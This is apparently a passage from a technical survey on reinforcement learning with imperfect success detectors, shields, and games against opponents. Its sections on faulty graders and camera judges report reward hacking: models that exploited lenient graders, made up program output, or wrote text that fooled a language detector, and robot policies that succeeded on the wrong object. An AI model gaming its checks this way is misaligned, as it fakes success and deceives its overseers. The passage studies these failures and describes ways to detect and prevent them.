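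The learner can estimate success rates even from a noisy verdict. Suppose the detector gives one verdict at the end of each episode, accepts a failed episode with probability f and rejects a successful one with probability h. If a policy truly succeeds with probability p, the recorded success rate is

r = f + (1 − f − h) · p.

The factor J = 1 − f − h is called Youden's index. A learner that knows f and h can solve for p, but any error in r grows by a factor of 1/J, so the learner needs 1/J² times as many samples for the same accuracy. With J = 0.5, estimating a success rate to within 0.05 takes 2,952 practice tries instead of 738.

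If J is positive and f and h are the same for every policy, the learner can find the best policy without knowing them, because a higher p always gives a higher r. Research on language models supports this. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program grades a model's answers and training reinforces the ones it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in such graders and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning. One of those studies reversed the verdicts on 40 per cent of the questions, which gives J = 0.2, and the model still reached 72 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76 per cent without the reversals. Another model in the same study collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed, so a positive J does not guarantee that a particular training method will work.

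### Goals without a deadline

Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in either of two rooms. It must press the button that matches its room, and it cannot undo a wrong press. It can read a detector as often as it likes, and each reading is independently correct with probability 0.9. If three more readings favour one room than the other, the odds are 729 to 1 that the robot is in that room. By waiting for a larger margin, the robot can bring its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes, but never to exactly 1, and it needs more memory the closer it gets.

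In a finite MDP with known states, a planner can limit its search to the finitely many memoryless policies on the product. Under partial observation, no such finite list is enough in general, and some questions become undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers them correctly for every model. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) identifies which questions are undecidable for robust POMDPs, where an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a known set at every step, as in an interval MDP. The table covers the case where the adversary sees the full state and the agent does not. "Exponential" means that an algorithm exists but needs exponential time in the worst case.

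| Goal | Can every run succeed? | Can the success probability be 1? | Can it get arbitrarily close to 1? | Can it reach a given threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid bad states forever | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential | Undecidable |
| Reach a target | Exponential | Exponential | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Visit a target infinitely often | Exponential | Exponential | Undecidable | Undecidable |
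| Visit bad states only finitely often | Exponential | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Any goal an automaton on infinite runs can express | Exponential | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

If both sides see the state, every question in the table is decidable, and the first three take linear time when the goal is to reach a target or avoid bad states. If the adversary's view is also limited, the table stays the same except that two entries are open problems, namely whether an agent can, with probability 1, reach a target or visit it infinitely often.

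The threshold question is undecidable for plain POMDPs, where the planner knows every probability exactly, as well as for robust ones. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every plain POMDP, whether some policy reaches a target with more than a given probability. Extra data cannot help, because a planner with the full model can already generate as many samples as it wants.

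### Errors that no sample reveals

The situation is worse when a detector has an unknown systematic error, as did the detector that fired in both of the robot's final states.

A detector that is accurate overall can still produce the same data in two different worlds. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from a shelf of 100 objects, and the detector fires on two of them, only one of which is a cup, so it is correct on 99 of the 100. The cup is the first of these two objects in one world and the second in the other. By the same argument as for the two rare doors, the learner fails to find a near-optimal policy in at least one of these worlds with probability at least ½.

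For the doors, the bound fell towards 0 as the number of samples grew. Here it stays at ½ however many samples there are, so the learner has neither a PAC guarantee nor convergence in the limit. This holds even though the task has a deadline and finitely many states, and even if the learner knows every transition probability and has a generative model.

### Why optimization makes systematic errors worse

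A learner that maximizes recorded success gets the same reward for a false positive as for a real success. Suppose a poster near the junction always triggers the robot's goal detector. A robot that acts at random finds the poster in one episode in 10,000 and reaches the goal in about half of all episodes, so the detector wrongly accepts only about 0.02 per cent of failed episodes. But going to the poster gives a recorded success rate of 1, while taking the short corridor gives 0.9. A trained robot therefore goes to the poster every time, the detector accepts all of its failures, and its true success rate is 0. More training data would only confirm that the poster has the higher recorded success rate.

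A false negative instead drives the learner away from one way of succeeding, but often there is another that the detector detects correctly.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding errors to an exact grader while training language models on arithmetic. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the grader also accepted answers close to the correct one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100 per cent by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. In other runs, the grader accepted any answer that contained a certain word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6 per cent with the exact grader, 64.3 per cent when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model mostly went on solving the problem after adding the word, but with "python" it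 wrote code and made up the output.

The grader's error rate before training did not predict how much it harmed the results. Egashira and colleagues also had the grader accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This grader accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one, but training with it gave worse results. By contrast, a grader that rejected every answer in English, and so almost every correct answer at first, only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other learned to write English that the language detector misclassified.

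Graders used in practice can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. On one mathematics benchmark, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based grader rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model grader rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. Such error rates are usually measured on a fixed set of answers and can change as the model being trained improves. One grader rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a strong one. In an experiment with a language-model grader, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the grader accepted.

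Natural false positives are not always this harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies a set of programming tests that persistently accepts wrong solutions to certain tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, these false positives inflated the training reward but did not affect accuracy on separate tests. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports an intermediate case in which a small language-model grader accepted slightly more of the correct programs than a larger one but also more wrong ones, and training with it gave worse results. Each grader was used in only one training run, so the comparison does not show that the false positives caused the worse results.

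### Cameras as judges of success

Robotics researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to judge whether a robot has completed a task. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a leading model that gave full marks to a robot holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it on the towel, and two out of five to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports that one policy's predicted reward rose throughout training on an assembly task, although the policy never completed the task. *VLAW* (2026) substantially reduced false positives with a stricter threshold, counting a run as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8.

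*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) isolated the effect of false positives in the video game Montezuma's Revenge by simulating a reward model with access to the game's internal state. False positives slowed learning considerably, and the paper concludes that they do more harm than missed rewards do.

These failures are easy to notice if someone measures true success. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found one that is harder to detect because true success rises at the same time. They trained robot policies with Robometer, a model that scores a run from eight video frames. One task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and another was to stack a red cube and leave a similar one alone. They counted "wrong-object failures", in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong drawer or cube.

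On one set of drawer runs, Robometer's success test accepted 89 per cent of the wrong-object failures and only 73 per cent of the real successes. Training with Robometer raised true success in the drawer simulation from 17 to 27 per cent, but it also raised wrong-object failures, as the table shows. The table's last column gives results for a corrected version of Robometer's score.

| Percentage of runs that are wrong-object failures | Before training | Trained with Robometer | Trained with the true outcome | Trained with the corrected score |
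|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, simulated | 14 | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Stacking, simulated, one arrangement of the cubes | 20 | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawer, physical robot | 8 | 24 | 10 | 11 |

A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. In the drawer task, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time, because most failures achieved little and scored low. When the failure was a wrong-object failure, the success scored higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

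Luo and colleagues explain the growth with a formula for training that penalizes departures from the initial policy. Ideally, this training multiplies the initial probability of each run with score r by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of all the runs rescaled together. In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32, so both became more common. Training on a detector's scores can therefore make a certain kind of failure more frequent even if the detector ranks successes above it.

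This gives a test that engineers can run before training. They label the outcomes of a few hundred runs of the initial policy and compare the average scores. The test predicted correctly in all nine of the main studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. In stacking, it correctly identified the one of three arrangements in which wrong-object failures would increase.

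The corrected score comes from new images of each run, in which the simulator has put every object the instruction does not mention back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress. The correction requires no labels, but it does need the simulator's record of where each object is, which the camera images do not reliably provide.

Using an exact grader for some training steps can also help. Egashira and colleagues found that using it in one step out of ten prevented most of the loss in performance when a faulty grader would only have stalled learning. They needed it in every second step when the faulty grader would have caused a collapse. The model usually kept the habit that the faulty grader rewarded but learned to combine it with correct answers.

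A person can also check the finished policy. If 299 randomly chosen recorded successes are all real, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than 1 per cent of the policy's recorded successes are false. The sample has to come from runs of the trained policy. In the poster example, a check of 299 recorded successes from before training would have a 94 per cent chance of finding no false ones.

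## Exploring by acting: distant states, resets and irreversible harm

A requirement such as "738 tries per corridor" can be met only if the robot can get to each corridor and come back for another try. Unlike a planner, which can examine any state of its model directly, a learner has to travel to a state before it can try anything there, and the trip may be very long or impossible to undo.

### The combination lock

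The usual example of a distant state is a combination lock. An agent passes through a row of 20 states and presses one of two buttons in each. The correct button moves it forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The lock opens after 20 correct presses in a row.

A planner works backwards from the open lock. It finds the button that opens the lock from the last state, then the button that leads to the last state from the one before, and so on, for 20 rounds in total.

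A learner that presses buttons at random has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of opening the lock on each attempt, so it needs about a million attempts on average, or 2.1 million presses. It receives no reward until the lock opens, so rewards do not guide its search.

An optimistic learner opens the lock far faster. R-MAX, the method from which Fu and Topcu's algorithm and ω-PAC descend, plans as if every action it does not yet know led straight to success. In the lock, the agent therefore heads for a button it has never pressed. If the button is wrong, the agent goes back to the start, but it never has to press that button again. There are 20 wrong buttons, so the lock opens by the 21st attempt, after at most 230 presses.

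This count assumes that each button always does the same thing. If the outcomes can vary, the learner has to press each button many times before it can treat the button's effect as known. The number of attempts then grows by that factor, but unlike with random pressing, it does not double with every extra state.

In any finite MDP, an optimistic plan is either nearly optimal or likely to lead to something the learner does not yet know, as in Fu and Topcu's proof. The learner can make only finitely many such discoveries, so exploration requires samples but does not by itself rule out a guarantee.

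Optimistic exploration can still require an enormous number of samples when a state takes a long time to reach under every policy. Suppose the right button works only half the time and otherwise sends the agent back to the start. Even an agent that knows the combination then needs 2.1 million presses on average. With a deadline of 100 presses, it opens the lock with a probability of only 0.004 per cent. Ignoring the lock therefore sacrifices almost no expected reward under that deadline, but sacrifices all of it when there is no deadline, because the agent would then eventually open the lock with probability 1.

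### What a generative model saves

With a generative model, the learner can query any state without first having to reach it. For the lock with unreliable buttons, nine queries of each button, or 360 in total, are enough to find the whole combination with more than 95 per cent confidence.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives the sharpest known sample counts for this kind of access. It covers goals that require an agent to visit a target infinitely often, possibly with a condition on a second target. For example, a robot may have to keep servicing machines and also, with at least a given probability, keep returning to its charger.

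Their count depends on two properties of the MDP, B and p. B is the longest expected time, over all memoryless deterministic policies and starting states, before a run reaches the states it will keep revisiting, and p is the smallest non-zero probability of a transition inside an end component. The table compares their result with two others, as Wagner and colleagues report them. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, and n is the number of states.

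| Result | Access | Samples per state and action |
|---|---|---|
| Voloshin and colleagues, 2022 | Generative model | 1/p_min + n²B/ε⁴ |
| Wagner and colleagues | Generative model | 1/p + B/ε² |
| Perez and colleagues | Resets and single steps | n²T³/ε⁴ on average, where T is the recurrence time |

Some of the difference between the last two rows probably comes from better algorithms and proofs rather than from having to travel, because the result of Voloshin and colleagues also contains ε⁴ even though their learner has a generative model. Wagner and colleagues prove that no algorithm with a generative model can improve on their count, apart from logarithmic factors. Neither of the other two results comes with a lower bound.

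The term 1/p remains because a generative model does not make rare transitions more frequent. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, one action leads to visiting the target infinitely often with probability ½. Another leads to a place from which the agent can keep returning to the target if one transition has a positive probability β, but not if β is 0. Every run settles within about two steps, so B is small whatever β is. The learner still has to find out whether β is 0, which takes about 1/p samples. For goals that only require reaching a target, the 1/p term disappears and B/ε² samples are enough.

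### One run and one trap

Resets matter most when an action is irreversible. Suppose a robot has a single run and faces two doors it has never tried. One leads to the goal and the other to a pit it cannot escape. The goal is behind the left door in world 1 and behind the right door in world 2. Both doors open at the first push, and the robot knows everything except which world it is in.

As with the two rare doors, the robot observes the same things in both worlds before it chooses, so in at least one of them it succeeds with probability at most ½, while the optimum is 1. Neither waiting longer nor knowing p_min (1 here) helps.

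With resets, the robot can learn which door is safe from one practice trip, and with a generative model it can learn this from one query. Without either, it can still find out by falling into the pit, but then it can no longer use what it has learned.

The first robot could pass what it learns to a second robot, but one run may not reveal enough. Suppose there are three doors, only one is safe, and each is equally likely to be the safe one. The first robot finds the safe door with probability 1/3. Otherwise it rules out one door, and the second robot has to guess between the other two. The second robot therefore chooses correctly with probability at most 2/3, however long the first robot's run lasts.

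Optimism makes traps more dangerous because an optimistic agent seeks out whatever it has not tried. If every wrong button in the combination lock were fatal, an optimistic learner would have only a one-in-a-million chance of opening the lock.

### Traps that come from the automaton

Combining a trap-free environment with an automaton can produce a product that has traps. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, by Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), studies learning from one endless run in environments where every state can be reached from every other. One of its specifications requires the proposition *a* to be eventually always true or eventually always false.

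Suppose a means that a lamp is on, and a robot can switch the lamp on and off any number of times. The automaton for this specification has to guess which of the two will happen, and it has one accepting state for each, with no path between them. If the automaton guesses "on", the robot can still turn the lamp off, but the automaton cannot change its guess. The assumption behind the best-known algorithms for one endless run therefore fails in the product, as it does for F g.

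Kazemi and colleagues repair this by adding an action that returns the automaton to its initial state at any time. The action does not change the environment, because the automaton is only a record in the learner's software. Erasing that record is harmless if the specification is an absolute liveness property, meaning that a successful run stays successful when any finite sequence of events is added before it. "Eventually g" and "infinitely often g" are examples.

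To stop the learner from resetting the automaton forever, each reset has a negative reward c, while each accepting transition gives 1. A policy that resets in a fraction f of all steps has an average reward of at most f · c + 1 − f. If f is 0.001, c must be below −999 to guarantee a negative average. The smallest possible f depends on the unknown environment, so nobody can be sure in advance that a given c is low enough. Choosing a discount factor poses the same difficulty.

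The repair does not work for safety goals. A robot that must never enter the nursery can drive out again if it does enter, but the run has already failed, and resetting the automaton would only hide that failure.

But a violation during training need not stop the learning. The probability of getting from one room to another doesn't depend on the automaton's state, so a robot that has entered the nursery can keep collecting useful data about the house. The automaton's trap matters when the training run itself has to satisfy the specification, for example because there is a baby in the nursery.

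### How a shield works

A shield is a program that prevents a learner from taking unsafe actions, both during and after training. It either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Researchers in reactive synthesis introduced shields in 2015, and Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to RL in 2018. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes this classical approach, which builds the shield from a formal safety specification and a simplified, usually pessimistic model of the environment.

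Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in their review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the computation is in effect the attractor construction with the roles reversed. It finds every state from which the environment can force an accident, and the shield then allows exactly the actions that cannot lead to any of these states.

Their example is a delivery drone in a wind that may push it off course. In a cell next to a building, the drone can fly north or east, but the wind could blow it into the building either way, so the cell is dangerous. Some cells two or three moves away are dangerous too, because the wind could keep pushing the drone towards the building. The shield has to act before the drone enters any of these cells.

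The shield needs to know which states are unsafe, which moves the environment can make and which state the agent is in. It does not need the probabilities of the moves, or details that are irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature or the delivery address. Leaving out such details can make the model much smaller. If the model contains moves that never happen in reality, the shield stays correct but may forbid too much, whereas it can fail if the model omits a move that does happen. Könighofer and colleagues write that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model", and that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

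Assuming the worst about every move can rule out all useful actions. Könighofer and colleagues therefore also describe shields that allow an action if the agent can afterwards keep the risk of an accident over a set number of steps below a threshold. Computing these shields requires probabilities, or bounds on them. In one test, wind had a 5 per cent chance of displacing a drone, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead. With thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than it did with no shield or with a threshold of zero, which forced it to fly all the way around a building.

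A threshold on each action does not limit the total risk. Suppose an agent acts four times and must keep the total probability of an accident at or below 0.1. Each time, it can choose a safe action or one with a 0.1 risk of an accident. The risky action meets the threshold every time, because the agent could choose only safe actions afterwards. If it chooses the risky action all four times, the probability of an accident is about 0.34.

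### Shields for an uncertain model

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) limit the total risk with a budget and learn the transition probabilities from samples. An action is allowed only if the average remaining budget over its possible outcomes is no larger than the current budget, where an accident counts as a budget of 1. In the example with four actions, the initial budget is 0.1. The risky action uses all of it, so the agent may take that action once and must then avoid further risk.

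Because the learner has only samples, the shield uses a confidence interval for each probability and calculates risk from the worst value in the interval. If the interval for an action's risk is 0.08 to 0.12, the agent may not take the action with probability 1, but it may take it with probability 5/6, which keeps the worst-case risk at 0.1.

The samples come from a simulator that the researchers can query at every state and action, so accidents during sampling do no harm. The shield also requires either the transition graph or a value for p_min, because an interval estimated from samples alone can never rule out a transition.

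Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions of each of three small environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the required safety level. Once there were enough samples to construct a shield, the agents met that level, and with more samples their rewards approached those of agents with an exact model. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes, too few to distinguish a safety probability of 0.99 from one of 0.95, but a shortfall that recurs across sample sizes is harder to attribute to chance.

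Recovery-based shielding relies on a trusted backup controller instead of a simulator. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes that an engineer supplies this controller and a set of states in which it keeps the system safe forever. The shield allows an action if the backup controller could afterwards return the system to that set without an accident. The shield predicts this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions.

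In all ten tasks, the method's measured safety probability at the end of training was 1, averaged over five training runs. It had temporary violations early in training, while the statistical model was still inaccurate. The proof does not cover this period because it assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are already reliable.

One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright but did not learn to hop. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the quality of the backup controller and the small size of its safe set. The backup controller came from a linear approximation of the simulator's equations of motion, so the method used knowledge of the dynamics although it is meant for settings where they are unknown.

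RECREG, by the same authors, learns its backup policy instead and has three modes. If the transition probabilities are known, it guarantees safety from the first step. If it has to estimate them, the guarantee applies only after the learner has visited every state and action on the order of

(H/ε)² · |S|

times, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. Here H is the number of steps within which any danger must show itself, and ε is the permitted error in the risk. For H = 10, ε = 0.01 and 100 states, that is 100 million visits to each state and action, including the dangerous ones. In the third mode, which has no model, the guarantee holds only in the limit.

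Goodall and Belardinelli report that the modes reached the required safety level in almost all of their small test environments, and that the exceptions were mostly in the larger ones. These results cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they leave out any accidents that happened earlier, while the agent was learning.

### How much a safety model has to contain

With all of these methods, the learner can guarantee safety during exploration only if it already has some of the knowledge that exploration was supposed to provide. The two-door example shows that this is unavoidable. A robot that does not know which door hides the pit cannot safely try either, so a shield with no further information must forbid both, and the robot never reaches the goal.

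Supporters of shielding can reply that a coarse model is often available and that safety requires only a small part of the full model. For example, an engineer may know where the buildings are and how far the wind can push a drone in one step, but not how often the wind blows or which route is fastest, which the learner can find out by flying.

This reply is convincing where people understand the hazards well, but a coarse model can rule out actions the robot needs. Suppose an engineer knows only that the short corridor might lead the two-corridor robot into the trap. A shield built from this fact forbids the short corridor, and the robot can practise at the door in the long corridor without risk. If the door opens with any positive probability q, the shield doesn't reduce the robot's chance of reaching the goal, because the long corridor succeeds with probability 1. If the door never opens,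 the robot stays at the junction forever, although the short corridor would have taken it to the goal with probability 0.9. If the engineer is more cautious and assumes that the long corridor might also lead to the trap, the robot has no safe action left, and no shield exists.

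## Opponents whose moves are only sampled

A shield has to allow for every move the environment can make, and reactive synthesis applies the same standard to whole specifications. A controller is correct only if it meets its specification against every sequence of permitted moves, including sequences nobody has observed.

### Solving a game backwards

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to an office, and a guard controls two of the places on the way. The game has five states.

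| State | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Yard | Robot | Gate, lobby |
| Gate | Guard | Office, or stay at the gate |
| Lobby | Guard | Office, lift |
| Lift | Robot | Office, yard |
| Office | Nobody | The robot has succeeded |

The attractor construction starts with the office and works backwards.

1. It adds the lift, because the robot can go straight from there to the office.
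2. It adds the lobby, because both of the guard's moves lead to the office or the lift.
3. It adds the yard, because the robot can go from there to the lobby.
4. It stops, because the gate is the only state left and the guard can keep the robot there forever.

The robot therefore wins from the yard by going to the lobby and, if the guard sends it to the lift, going from the lift to the office. It arrives within three moves, whatever the guard does. The second step of the construction needs the complete list of the guard's moves from the lobby. If the guard could also lock the robot in the lobby, neither the lobby nor the yard would be in the winning region.

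Simple goals can be solved quickly on a known game graph. Computing the attractor takes linear time, and Latha and colleagues list quadratic time for visiting a target infinitely often. For full LTL, most of the running time comes from the automaton. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that LTL synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula in the worst case. The doubly exponential function 2^(2ⁿ) is about 4 billion for n = 5 and has 309 digits for n = 10.

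Engineers often avoid this cost by using a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". Its formulas have the form

(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ),

together with rules about the first step and about what may change from one step to the next. For example, a robot may have to deliver parcels forever, provided that the guard keeps coming back to open the door. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar showed in 2006 that GR(1) synthesis takes time cubic in the number of states. That number still doubles with every added proposition, so 20 propositions give about a million states.

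### What a sampled opponent hides

Now suppose the robot has to learn what the guard can do, and the guard opens the gate every time during training. The learned graph has no move that keeps the robot at the gate, so the attractor construction adds the gate in the first round. The route through the gate then seems to be the shortest safe one, with two moves instead of three. If the guard later keeps the gate shut, the robot never arrives.

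A gate that jammed at random would be less of a problem than one controlled by a guard. If p_min is 0.1, then 29 openings in a row rule out a jam with 95 per cent confidence. This calculation assumes that the probability of a jam is the same on every try, which need not hold for a guard, who can open the gate a million times and then stop.

More training does not help against such a guard. Suppose two buildings look the same but have different guards. Guard A can keep the gate shut but cannot detain anyone in the lobby, while Guard B can detain the robot in the lobby but cannot keep the gate shut. Both guards let the robot through everywhere during training and obstruct it as much as they can afterwards.

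To succeed, the robot must go first to the lobby against guard A and first to the gate against guard B. The training data are the same in both buildings, so by the argument for the two rare doors, the robot's success probability is at most ½ in at least one building, although the optimal probability is 1 in both.

In the door example, more samples or a deadline helped. Here the bound stays at ½ however long the robot trains, even though the robot needs only three moves. Resets do not help, and neither does p_min, which is 1 because every move has only one possible outcome.

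This difficulty arises because the guard behaves differently after training. If the guard always followed one fixed rule, possibly randomized, that depended only on the current state, the robot would face an ordinary MDP.

An opponent can also prevent the learner from seeing most of the game. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) describes a game where the opponent moves first and can send the learner straight to its target. No opponent trying to win would do this, but an opponent that does it in every training run ends each run before the learner sees anything else.

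### Who chooses the opponent's moves in training

If the learner chooses both players' moves during training, it can try each of the opponent's moves as often as its own. Ashok and colleagues assume either this control or an opponent who "plays fairly", because an opponent could otherwise avoid her best strategy while the learner collects data. Such control is possible in a simulator, but a robot cannot make a real burglar attempt every kind of break-in.

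A list of the permitted moves is enough if the outcome of each move is certain, because the learner can then solve the game backwards. If outcomes are random and the opponent never makes one of the permitted moves in training, the learner has to assume the worst about that move's outcome. As with shields, this assumption can rule out every useful action.

Without control or a list, the learner's results support only a weaker claim, about the opponents it has met. For example, 299 straight wins against opponents drawn at random from a population show, with 95 per cent confidence, a win rate of at least 99 per cent against that population. The figure does not cover an opponent from outside the population, or one who has studied the learner for weaknesses.

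Brafman and Tennenholtz's original R-MAX (2002) gives a guarantee of this weaker kind for games with rewards. The opponent plays freely, but the learner knows which moves the opponent has and sees each move it makes. As in Fu and Topcu's proof, the learner either earns nearly the reward that optimal play guarantees or is likely to observe something new. The result bounds the reward lost against the actual opponent, but it does not show that the final strategy is good against moves the opponent never made.

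Most learning algorithms for temporal goals instead choose both players' moves. They work on stochastic games, in which a controller and an opponent take turns and each move can have random outcomes. *Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Stochastic Games with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wen and Topcu, 2016) gives a PAC algorithm, based on R-MAX, for LTL goals that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express and that the controller can achieve with probability 1 against any opponent. The learned strategy achieves the goal with probability 1 and comes within ε of the best discounted reward. Asadi and colleagues classify this as a setting where both players share one learning algorithm and all information.

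Later work removed the restriction to goals that the controller can achieve with certainty, but gave a weaker guarantee. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) requires neither the transition graph nor the probabilities. It uses minimax-Q, a version of Q-learning that takes the highest estimate at the controller's states and the lowest at the opponent's. The algorithm converges if it tries every action of both players infinitely often. For general LTL goals, it learns only a lower bound on the best satisfaction probability. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a different type of automaton to learn a controller that is optimal against the worst opponent if a parameter is small enough. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Hahn,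 Perez and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result.

| Work | What the learner needs to know | Who chooses the opponent's moves in training | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and Topcu | That the goal is achievable with probability 1 | An algorithm shared by both players | PAC |
| Ashok and colleagues | p_min | The learner, or an opponent who plays fairly | PAC bounds on the probability of reaching a target |
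| Hahn and colleagues | Nothing about the transitions | The learner | Convergence, if a parameter is small enough |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | Nothing about the transitions | The learner | Convergence, if a parameter is small enough |
| Asadi and colleagues | A bound on the time successful runs take | A second learner that helps to explore | PAC, for reaching a target |

Games are harder to learn than MDPs even when the learner controls both players. One reason is that a run stays in an end component only if neither player leaves. Suppose the robot and the guard take turns in a loop. The robot can leave through an exit that gives it a success probability of 0.3, and the guard can leave through one that gives the robot 0.6. The guard prefers to stay, so the loop is worth 0.3 to the robot, although every number from 0.3 to 0.6 satisfies the value equations. Ashok and colleagues therefore lower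 the upper bound to the value of the robot's best exit. If the guard also had an exit worth 0.1 that the learner had never seen, the true value at the guard's state would be 0.1, not the calculated 0.3.

The algorithm ran for 30 minutes on each of five game problems with between 1,240 and 62,245 states. When the learner knew only p_min, the bounds on the success probability were 0.05 apart in one problem and 0.86 in another. In the other three, they were still 0 and 1. When the learner also knew how many next states each action had, the bounds were at most 0.1 apart in all five.

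Hahn and colleagues extend their earlier method of ending runs at random. Their automaton gives each transition a number called its priority, and the controller wins if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is odd. With k priorities numbered from 0, a transition of priority i ends the run with probability ε^(k−i), as a success if i is odd and as a failure if i is even. Suppose k is 3, ε is 0.01 and a run alternates between priorities 1 and 2. The controller should lose this run, because 2 is even. The run ends with probability 0.0001 after each transition of priority 1 and 0.01 after each transition of priority 2, so about 99 per cent of such runs end as failures. As with the earlier method, reducing the error requires longer episodes.

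Their automaton has to be deterministic because an opponent can exploit a guess. The earlier specification, for example, requires a lamp to be eventually always on or eventually always off. Suppose the lamp is on and the guard can switch it off permanently. Every run then meets the specification, but if the automaton has to guess, the guard can make it reject every run by waiting for the guess "on" and then switching the lamp off. If the automaton never guesses "on", the guard leaves the lamp on.

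In the experiments, Hahn and colleagues fixed the controller's learned strategy and used a model checker to find the opponent's best reply. The strategy was optimal or within 0.01 of it in 13 of 14 games. In the remaining game, where two robots moved on a grid, the learner underestimated its opponent. It estimated its success probability at 1, and only checking the strategy against the full model showed that the probability was 0.94.

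Asadi and colleagues give each player its own learning algorithm instead of using central control. Each player sees only the states where it moves. Both algorithms treat unexplored states as extra targets, so the opponent helps with exploration instead of hiding its moves. The two learners then solve a version of the game with a deadline by working backwards one step at a time.

Choosing the deadline is harder than in an MDP because the opponent may stall. In one of their examples, the opponent can end the game, giving the learner a 0.8 probability of success, or stall, giving it a 0.001 probability of success at each step. Without a deadline, the learner would succeed with probability 1 if the opponent stalled forever, so the opponent ends the game. With a deadline of 100 steps, stalling keeps the learner's probability of success below 0.1, so the opponent stalls.

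The algorithm therefore needs a number L such that, against every strategy of the opponent, some best reply has an expected conditional distance (the average length of successful runs) of at most L. In the example, L is 1,001. The number of samples grows as |S|³|A|L⁷/ε¹⁰, which is about 10³³ for this four-state game with ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. This sample bound is polynomial but far from practical, and it applies only if the opponent follows its part of the algorithm during training.

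### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP limits the opponent without fixing its behaviour. It generalizes the interval MDP by letting the opponent choose, for each state and action, from any given set of probability distributions, not just a set defined by intervals. If each set contains one distribution, the model is an ordinary MDP. If the sets contain every distribution over the permitted next states, the opponent can choose the next state as freely as the guard does.

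If the sets allow the gate to stay shut with probability at most 0.1 on each try, the robot eventually gets through with probability 1, even if the adversary changes the probability between tries. If the sets allow the gate to stay shut with probability 1, the robot's guaranteed probability of getting through is 0. As in an MDP with an unknown graph, a small change in the sets can greatly change the guarantee for an unbounded goal.

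*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the highest probability with which an agent can guarantee any goal that an automaton on infinite runs can express. The adversary chooses transition probabilities from sets that are assumed to be described by linear inequalities, and its choice for one state and action is assumed not to restrict its choices elsewhere. Under these assumptions, both the agent and the adversary have optimal memoryless policies on the product of the model and the automaton.

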